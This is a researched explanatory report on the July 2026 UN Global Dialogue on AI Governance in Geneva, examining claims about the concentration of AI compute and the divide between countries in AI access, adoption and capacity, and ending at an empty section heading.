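# Compute concentration and the AI divide at the July 2026 UN Geneva Dialogue

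## The Geneva Dialogue and the terms used there

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a United Nations forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its first session, the Geneva Dialogue, took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Developing countries and a number of mid-sized economies complained there that a few companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, hold the chips, computing power and know-how behind advanced AI, and that the rest of the world has to live with the results.

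UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave three warnings in his opening speech, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The second was that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the computing power, data and skilled people that the leading AI systems depend on. He said that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures, and that the longer the world waits, "the harder that concentration sets".

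Only part of Guterres's statement can be measured. A few days earlier, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) had made nearly the same point. It names computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI, and places all of them with a handful of firms in a handful of countries. Guterres's claim that most nations have had no say is a political judgement, and his claim that concentration becomes entrenched over time is a forecast for which he offered no evidence in the speech.

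Guterres's first warning was about speed. He said AI reached a billion people in two years, compared with 15 for the internet, and that AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight. His third was that machine-made lies can be as persuasive as the truth, and that people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Neither warning is directly about who holds the computing power, although speed matters to countries that want a say and do not yet have one. His remedy for concentration, which he presented under capacity, was a network of training and research centres and a forthcoming proposal for a Global Fund for AI. He did not ask the companies or countries that hold the computing power to give any of it up.

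### Where the Dialogue came from

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. In its AI chapter, they promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They also promised to promote cooperation on "affordable compute resources", so computing power was on the UN's agenda well before the Geneva Dialogue. *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, reprints the chapter.

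Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted the outcome by consensus as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The formal launch followed in New York on 25 September 2025 (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*).

Many countries wanted a UN forum even though the G7, the OECD and a series of AI summits were already working on AI governance. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke attributes this to the UN's legitimacy, since only the UN lets every country take part. Oweke negotiated on AI there for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke compares the Dialogue with two other recent UN projects, a convention on international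 tax and a platform for indebted states, where developing countries are trying to correct arrangements that others designed. With AI, they hoped to get involved early, before they came to depend on technology and rules they had no part in making.

### What the Assembly allowed it to do

The resolution provides for one meeting a year of at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York and always alongside another UN event. The President of the General Assembly picks two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. For Geneva, President Annalena Baerbock chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia.

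The Assembly listed seven topics, which the organisers compressed into four thematic discussions:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural and technical implications;
- bridging AI divides, meaning the gaps between countries in their ability to use, build, adapt and govern AI;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different countries' rules;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

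Concentration is not on the Assembly's list. The nearest entries are "capacity gaps", which includes helping developing countries to build capacity in high-performance computing, and the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models. Both went into the discussion on divides, so a delegate who wanted to talk about who owns the world's AI chips had to do it in a discussion about what poorer countries lack. That framing probably suits the countries that have the chips, because they can respond to a shortage with aid and training, while reducing concentration might require measures they would like less.

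The Assembly also confined the Dialogue to non-military AI, which is awkward for a debate about chips. Guterres acknowledged in Geneva that the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield, and military use is one of the main reasons governments restrict chip exports.

The organisers consulted for six months before the Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first.

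The advance programme, published in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave Monday morning to the opening ceremony, the scientists' report and plenary speeches by governments and other participants. On Monday afternoon, the discussions on opportunities and on divides ran in parallel for three hours. The discussions on safety and on human rights did the same on Tuesday morning, so a government that sent one person had to miss half of the thematic programme. Tuesday afternoon held a session on existing governance initiatives, more speeches by governments, and a closing plenary titled "Dialogue of Dialogues". That phrase also refers to the approach of linking existing AI governance efforts instead of replacing them.

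Participants did not negotiate a binding text in those two days and had no mandate to do so. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups, describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum without binding outputs. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards, which has less political weight than a negotiated text because states do not negotiate its wording.

The Dialogue could still lead to something firmer. Its second session meets in New York in May 2027, where the co-chairs are to lead governments to "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At that review, states could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, begin work on a legal instrument, or end the Dialogue altogether. Although the resolution uses the word "annually",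 the Assembly fixed venues only for 2026 and 2027 and left any continuation to the review. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, reports that participants at a July meeting on AI cooperation raised the same concern, noting that the Dialogue has a mandate to convene only once more.

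### The Scientific Panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

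The Panel's job is to summarise existing research once a year in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" form. The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027. Bengio told the Geneva plenary that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' role. The co-chairs' reason, according to Tanner and colleagues, is that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

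In practice the distinction is less clear. In the preliminary United Nations report, the Panel writes that better global access to computing power would make lagging countries less dependent, that countries may need to form coalitions to pool what AI development requires, and that Guterres's proposed fund "may help". These statements are effectively recommendations, though they aren't phrased that way. Governments can fairly cite the Panel's findings on concentration, but it is harder to cite the Panel as neutral on the remedies.

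There is also some doubt about how firmly all 40 members support each finding. In Geneva, Ressa described the report as the minimum on which they all agree. But according to the printed disclaimer, which is safer to rely on, the members affirm only broad agreement, and none of them has to endorse every point.

### Chips, compute and models

People in the AI field use "compute" as a noun for the computing power that chips and data centres provide. Most large-scale AI work runs on AI accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for AI calculations. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. Engineers first designed it to draw images on a screen, and it suits AI because it performs many simple calculations at once. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with the power supply, cooling and network cables the chips need.

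An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes little compute, but every use adds to the total, so a popular service needs a great deal.

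Much of the argument about concentration depends on this difference. A ministry can run a modest model on a few of its own machines, or rent time in someone else's data centre, even if its country is far from able to train a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a country that could train last year's best model may not be able to train this year's.

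What a developer releases determines who may use a finished model and on what terms. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the model itself and gives customers access through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The developer sets the conditions and can withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model. The Panel distinguishes this from an open-source model, whose developer also releases some of what others would need to reproduce it, such as the training data. Many speakers use the two terms interchangeably.

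The Panel rates outsiders' control over these kinds of model as none for proprietary models, medium for open-weight ones and medium to high for open-source ones. The developer's power to prevent misuse falls as outsiders' control rises. The Panel calls that power "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" once the weights are released. Even when the weights are free, a government with few chips still needs someone to supply the accelerators to run them.

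### Names for groups of countries

The diplomatic terms are less precise than the technical ones. "Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific. It includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it.

"The G77 and China" is a more definite term. It refers to the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven states founded the G77 in 1964, and it has kept the name while growing to more than 130 members. It usually speaks jointly with China. China is one of the two countries where compute and leading models are concentrated, yet many of the countries it speaks with object to that concentration. When the group criticises the dominance of a few, its members may not all have the same few in mind.

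A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence that is not an AI superpower. There is no agreed list of middle powers, and the term overlaps with "Global South". Oweke describes Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta as capitals of regional powers that want more control over their AI infrastructure and rules. Both terms could apply to India, Brazil and Indonesia.

### Checking what people said

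The most convenient source for much of what delegates said in Geneva is an online tool that transcribes recordings of UN meetings using automatic speech recognition. The United Nations warns on the tool's information page that the transcripts are not official records and that names may be wrong. The tool transcribes the interpreters' audio channels as well as the original sound, so an English transcript of a speech in French or Spanish may contain the interpreter's words. The UN's *Disclaimer concerning simultaneous interpretation* states that only the speech in its original language is authentic.

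The transcripts contain some obvious errors. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations transcript of the opening plenary, gives Maria Ressa's first name as "Mario" and the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on the information society, as the "Wissensforum". Numbers can also be wrong, which is harder to notice. A UN official told the plenary that more than 170 countries were present, but in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the transcript of a press briefing the same day, Tammsaar's count appears as "107 of the 170 countries". Names and figures from these transcripts need checking against the speaker's written statement or the video before they are quoted.

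## How concentrated computing power is, and how it is measured

Most of the figures on concentration that speakers used in Geneva come from a handful of data sets that measure different things. Some researchers count data centres, while others add up the computing power inside them and assign it either to the country where the chips are or to the company that owns them. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute are about 15%, 10% or 5%, depending on the source and method.

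### Who leads at each stage

American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the world's AI accelerators, and the United Nations Scientific Panel's report puts its share of the global market at 80% or more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, gives a lower figure of over 60%, but this is Nvidia's share of all AI computing power, a total that includes the chips Google and Amazon design themselves. China's main designer, Huawei, is far behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

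Chipmaking depends heavily on companies outside the two dominant countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, including those designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. ASML in the Netherlands dominates the market for machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. According to the Panel, TSMC and ASML each hold at least 80% of the world market for their part of the process. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which moves large amounts of data in and out of them quickly. Its leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

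China leads at none of these stages and, by Epoch AI's estimate, is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The United States is exposed too, because most of the chips in its data centres come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The world's compute also depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have little of it themselves.

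The usual measure of data centres is a count of buildings. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, followed by Germany with 529, the United Kingdom with 523 and China with 449. Germany and the United Kingdom rank above China despite having far less AI compute. The researchers warn that such counts ignore the size of a facility, its computing capacity and how much of it is in use. Many of these data centres probably have little to do with AI.

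Computing power is most concentrated in its ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, own over 70% of the world's AI compute. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they build data centres on a larger scale than anyone else. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

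According to the Panel, American and Chinese companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States has far more private investment in AI, however. Shimabukuro (2026), citing the Stanford index, puts it at $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly 23 times the Chinese total. These figures exclude Chinese state spending, so the real investment gap is probably smaller.

Speakers who named "two countries" in Geneva were therefore grouping a very large share with a much smaller one. By the best recent estimate, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The gap between their largest single sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

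### Location, ownership and legal control

A 2025 paper on "AI compute sovereignty" by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, which the Panel cites, examines who controls AI infrastructure at the level of territories, cloud providers and accelerators. A government that asks which country a data centre is in, which country's company runs it, and who supplies its chips and on what legal terms may well get three different answers.

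To compare different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of simple calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world had between 17 and 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

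Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and fills it with Nvidia chips exported from the United States under licence. If the chips are equal to one million H100s, they make up about 5% of the end-2025 total, or roughly as much as all Chinese companies own together.

| Method of counting | Who is credited with the 5% | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
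| By location | United Arab Emirates | Tax, inspect and regulate the site, or cut off its electricity |
| By owner | The American company, and so the United States | Choose the customers, set prices and decide what the chips run |
| By legal control | Chiefly the US government | Attach conditions to the licence and refuse further chips |

If an Emirati company bought the same chips outright, the second row would change but the third would not. A Gulf government can therefore have a large share of the world's compute, by location and even by ownership, and still need US approval for its next shipment of chips. This is a problem for the Panel's view that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and leverage, because domestic compute gives a government some leverage over the operator but much less over the country that licenses the chips.

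It can be hard to say who owns a computing facility. Epoch AI keeps a data set of large AI clusters, which are groups of accelerators that work together. It includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is to build and run in partnership with several American companies. The entry lists both sides as users but gives no owner. In other cases, a developer or outside investor may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, so Epoch AI describes its attribution of ownership as informal.

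The companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. A count by owner attributes all of this rented compute to the cloud providers. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and neither a count by location nor a count by owner includes it under China.

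### What the Scientific Panel found

The Panel relied on others' measurements of concentration, so its findings can only be as good and as recent as its sources. It took its market shares from a 2025 OECD paper on competition in AI infrastructure, its figures on models from the Stanford index, and its figures on compute from a study of AI supercomputers by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim.

Besides the shares of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the United Nations report covers three markets in which the three largest companies together hold over 60%: high-bandwidth memory, cloud services, and access to AI models through an API. According to the report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. As a result, the Panel writes, companies internally make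 many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and who may use a model.

The Panel's main economic concern is economic rent, the income a firm earns because its customers lack alternatives. Where a few suppliers dominate, even firms outside the AI industry pay it. AI may also reduce revenue for governments that rely on taxing wages, by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital in a few countries. The Panel lists regulatory capture as a possible political effect, and it expects wider access to compute to reduce the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

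These are mostly statements about what concentration could do. The Panel has good evidence that the markets are concentrated, but much less on how often suppliers have used their position against a dependent country. It lists the global AI supply chain among the subjects needing further investigation.

### Testing the figures used in Geneva

Saudi Arabia told the Dialogue that two countries have 90% of the world's compute. This number is almost certainly the sum of the Panel's shares for the two countries, 75% and 15%. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) had already given the same total, saying that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. But the Panel's shares cover only the 500 largest known clusters, which leaves out smaller installations and any large ones that their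 owners have not disclosed. The data were also already old by July 2026, since Epoch AI gives the same shares, about three-quarters and 15%, for May 2025.

Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the discussion on safety, was more careful. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript, she puts the United States' share of the computing power "among the 500 largest known AI clusters" at roughly 75%, and China's at 15%. She departed from the Panel only in saying that the United States "held" the compute, where the Panel wrote that it was located there.

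A newer estimate, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, puts the combined share of the United States and China at about 82%, below the Panel's 90%. Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic chip production to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. It found that 72% of the compute ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for the rest of the world, nearly twice the Panel's figure. One likely reason for the difference is that the very largest clusters are mostly American, so a list of the top 500 understates what other countries have in smaller ones. "About four-fifths" would be a safer figure than 90%, ideally with a note that most of that share is in the United States.

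China's share is the hardest to measure. The ownership estimate of just over 5% excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled amount at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. That would put China's total at about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 10 to 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and close to the customs figure. China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power instead of calculations per second and gets about 11% for China, probably because Chinese companies own less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

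Costa Rica also cited a count of notable AI models in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The figures come from the Panel, which attributes them to the Stanford index. But Stanford HAI lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea and one each for Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The index relies on a database that Epoch AI keeps updating, and the Stanford researchers used a copy from 12 February 2026, so the Panel may have used a later version. In both counts, the United States has a little over half of the models and China about a third.

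Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being widely cited. The Stanford researchers say the list is not a census. They assign a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a joint project can count twice. A team in Nairobi that adapts an existing model to Swahili would probably not appear. The list is a fair guide to who works at the frontier. OpenAI alone had 19 models on it, more than the 13 that Costa Rica gave for the whole world outside the United States and China.

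The count also makes China look closer to the United States in compute than it is, because small and enormous models count equally. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, although it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have stopped reporting the figures. The count similarly makes the rest of the world's share of compute look larger than it is. Poleg's public data dashboard adds up the estimated training compute of the models in the same database and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

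Libya said Africa has under 2% of the world's data centres, a figure that counts buildings. This is plausible, since no African country is among the 15 with the most data centres in the Stanford index. Those 15 together have about 9,500, so 2% of the world total would be roughly 200 for all of Africa, about as many as Brazil has.

A share of data centres may be a poor measure of a share of compute. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports that the Brazilian moderator Fabro Steibel told a UN internet governance meeting in June 2025 that Brazil had 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power. If the ratio is similar in Africa, Libya's figure makes the continent's position look considerably better than it is.

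Costa Rica put Latin America and the Caribbean at 1% of the world's AI investment, and its representative told the safety discussion that Africa attracted 3% of data-centre investment in 2024. She did not name a source for the African figure. Neither figure should be quoted without saying which investment it covers. The Latin American one is believable but cannot be checked without that definition. American and Chinese private investment in AI came to about $298 billion in 2025, so 1% of a world total measured that way would be at least $3 billion. According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres said in his opening speech that private investment in AI infrastructure alone had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and 1% of that would be nearly $5 billion.

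GeekWire (2026) reported that fewer than 1,000 GPUs are available across Africa for researchers and developers to train models on local-language data. The number comes from its account of a talk that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave by video to a conference in Seattle on 15 May 2026. The article gives no source for the number and does not quote Gill's exact words. The number does not cover GPUs that African banks, telephone companies or cloud providers use for other purposes, so shortening the claim to "Africa has fewer than 1,000 GPUs" changes its meaning. The original claim may be right, and even if the true number were ten times as high, Google alone would have far more, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s.

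### Why compute concentrates

The first reason is cost. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and very few companies or governments can afford to spend at that level. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue from 2024 to 2026.

Economies of scale favour large companies. A developer pays to train a model only once, so the expense per customer is far lower with a hundred million customers than with a hundred thousand. Revenue from customers pays for more chips and a better model, which brings in more customers. According to Epoch AI, this is why OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, although most AI compute still goes to other users. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies combined,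 which leaves them less to spend even when they can get the chips. The Panel adds that developers increasingly need a frontier model to help them produce the next one.

Entering chipmaking takes experience as much as money. Stanford HAI describes high barriers at every layer of the supply chain, where a newcomer would need specialised equipment and decades of expertise. This is why even China, which has plenty of capital and a strong incentive to replace TSMC, has not done so.

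Electricity limits where data centres can go. By the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, nearly the peak demand of New York State. About 40% of that was for the chips, and the rest was for cooling, networking and other equipment. Several of the planned sites that Epoch AI lists would each need a gigawatt or more, and one gigawatt is about a seventh of New Zealand's peak demand. A country with an unreliable grid can't host a site like that. Electricity can also draw compute away from the United States, as it has begun to do in the Gulf.

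American export controls, by contrast, are a deliberate attempt to keep advanced chips from certain buyers. They cut China's legal supply and also limit what Huawei can make, since it depends on foreign memory. They have pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier controls, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute in China. The controls have also led to smuggling. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Export controls probably raise the American share of the world's compute and lower China's. For a country without compute from either, this may only reduce the number of possible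 suppliers.

Speakers at the 2025 meeting that Digital Watch covered argued that the concentration of computing power reinforces itself. Elena Estavillo Flores, an economist and former Mexican telecoms regulator, called the barriers "self-perpetuating" because investment goes to places that already have compute. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI replied, in effect, that unequal access was only part of the problem because everyone needs more compute. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but the point is fair, since a ministry with a small budget is bidding against the richest companies in the world while chips are scarce.

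### Whether concentration is rising

Among companies, ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The estimate misses some owners and rests partly on analysts' guesses about who bought what, but these flaws are unlikely to account for a rise of eight points in under two years. The share owned by Chinese companies fell over the same period, at least when smuggled chips are excluded. These figures give some support to Guterres's warning that concentration hardens with time.

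The trend among countries is unclear. The Panel's estimate of 75% for the United States and the later estimate of 72% use different methods and cover different sets of chips, so the difference between them doesn't show that the US share is shrinking. Europe 2031 forecasts a modest spread by 2031, with China at around 15% of the world's compute, Europe at 5% and other countries outside the United States at 11%. The United States would still have nearly 70%, and much of the growth elsewhere depends on very large projects that are still unfinished.

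Some inputs to AI are spreading faster than compute, so a country can have excellent researchers and still have to rent the computers they use. China now leads in research publications, citations and patents granted, and Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head.

A country's share of the world's AI compute can fall even as its own compute grows. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, so a country that doubled its compute in a year would still have lost about two-fifths of its share.

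## The AI divide: access, adoption and capacity

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to use, build, adapt and govern AI. A country can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, its hospitals might use a chatbot every day even though nobody in the country has tested it or could have built it, and it works badly in the language most patients speak.

In the United Nations report, the Scientific Panel first defines the AI divide narrowly, as the gap between those with access to AI and those without, and then argues that access is only part of the problem. Speakers in Geneva used the term in both this sense and a broader one, often without saying which they meant.

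### The digital divide and compute concentration

The older term "digital divide" refers to the gap between people with and without an internet connection. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline, according to the Panel. A connection is also hard to define. In the session on AI divides, transcribed in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), Lesotho's deputy minister said that the country has 100% connectivity, presumably meaning network coverage, but that only half of its people have internet access. Some have to walk elsewhere to charge a phone.

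According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres warned in his opening speech that the digital divide could harden into an AI divide. The two overlap, because someone who is offline can't use a chatbot. But a country with broadband in every home may still have nobody who can check the AI system its hospitals are about to buy.

A country's share of the world's AI compute is a poor guide to how widely its people use AI. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute but ranks 21st in the share of working-age people who use generative AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

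When the moderator asked the acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, to define the AI divide, he instead described a cause of it, unequal investment. He said the least developed and lower-middle-income countries receive only 10% of investment in strategic sectors such as AI, semiconductors and clean energy, half their share in other industries. He called this gap "upstream" of the AI divides.

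Lesotho's deputy minister disagreed with the usual emphasis on compute, saying that the country's main barrier is data, followed by skills. Most of its public records are fragmented or unstructured. The minister argued that once data and skills were in place, demand would attract compute. That is probably too optimistic while chips are so scarce, but putting data and skills first makes sense for many ministries, since a government without usable records has little use for a GPU.

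Governments could narrow the AI divide through training and better data without reducing anyone's share of the hardware. The human rights group Manushya Foundation objects to roughly this approach. Its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) accuses the Panel of gathering damning evidence of concentration and then retreating into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies".

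### Three senses of the divide

Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), opened the Geneva session by distinguishing the divide in access from the one in adoption. Developing countries put the most stress on a third divide, in capacity.

- **Access:** whether people and institutions in a country can get AI tools, and the compute to run them, at a price they can afford.
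- **Adoption:** whether they put those tools to work, and whether their institutions can keep that use safe and inclusive.
- **Capacity:** whether the country has the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions to develop, adapt and govern AI, beyond merely using it.

Opp was worried about AI that enters a country through government purchasing and outside vendors faster than its institutions can cope. An adoption gap usually means that some countries use too little AI, but on Opp's view a country can be on the wrong side of the adoption divide because its use is rising quickly.

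Opp put skills and capacity under access. Separating them from access is more useful, because a government can buy AI subscriptions quickly but can't acquire the staff to evaluate them as quickly. His co-host from the UN's disaster risk office came closer to describing capacity when she said countries should be able to develop, adapt, evaluate and govern AI, and should not come to depend on technology they cannot question or change.

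The Panel divides capacity into infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern AI and use it in public services. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations report. The Panel finds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand how fast the technology is changing. Maria Ressa told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. She called this a structural fact and not a failure of will.

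### From having a tool to gaining from it

The Panel describes a chain that runs from the technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. Access, through infrastructure, cloud services and APIs, determines who could use AI but creates no economic value by itself. Adoption means building AI into everyday work and decisions, which requires skills, good data, changes to how an organisation operates, and room to experiment. Cost, uncertainty about the return and resistance to change can delay adoption. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries. Effects on productivity and jobs appear only after diffusion.

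Factories had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. The Panel expects AI to follow a similar path.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and led them through the steps, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the pupils without AI, and the tutor group did 127% better. But the chatbot group underperformed in a later assessment. The Panel calls this an "illusion of competence". The chatbot and tutor groups both had access to AI, so the difference between them came from the design of the tool. The Panel says the guided tutor reduced the harm to learning, but it does not say that pupils who used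 it ended up ahead of those without AI.

In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the programme with saving the sight of thousands of people, but only in combination with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. This makes sense, since a diagnosis does little for a patient who cannot get treatment, but the Panel describes no comparison with a place that had the software but lacked the clinics.

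Other examples are weaker. Health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, but their response doesn't show whether patients' health improved. The Panel reports better outcomes from a similar tool in Kenya, which worked in English. Panel member Bilal Mateen is the first author of that study. As proof of the benefits of local design, the Panel also cites an AI health assistant that sorted patients correctly 93% of the time, against 85% for a foreign rival. Its source is a trade magazine article about a product of the Russian company Sber, which would be an unwise basis for policy.

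The Panel admits that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal jobs. So it has good grounds for saying that access does not guarantee a benefit, but far less evidence on which investments would help people in places like rural Malawi benefit from access.

Half of Lesotho's people don't have internet access. For them access is still the first problem, so the slogan "capacity, not access" can mislead. Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum heard versions of it throughout the Dialogue, according to her account of the second day.

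### Languages

Developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 living languages. Ressa gave the plenary an example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. One patient was told, through machine translation, that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides.

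The Panel does not say how often such mistakes happen, but these examples show why the divide should not be measured by access alone. A nurse in Tigray who relies on such a translation has access to AI and has adopted it, but the patient could be worse off than without it. According to the United Nations report, models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local dangers, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

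The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI but remain unserved. The number comes from a 2026 study co-written by Anna Korhonen, another Panel member. If the estimate is right, these languages are unserved mostly because nobody has paid for the work, and public money for data sets and tests could help fairly soon. The Panel does not say how many people speak them. Several thousand other languages lack these foundations.

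So far, AI models seem to have improved most in languages that already have plenty of digital text. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages, with South Korea, Thailand and Japan making the biggest gains. But the Panel cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not closing. Both can be true, because Japanese and Korean have far more training text than Tigrinya does.

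Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a Panel member who works at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Nairobi, advised the Geneva session against expecting one model to understand every language and context. He would start from a local problem and the resources available to solve it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local needs instead of building frontier models.

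### How many people use AI

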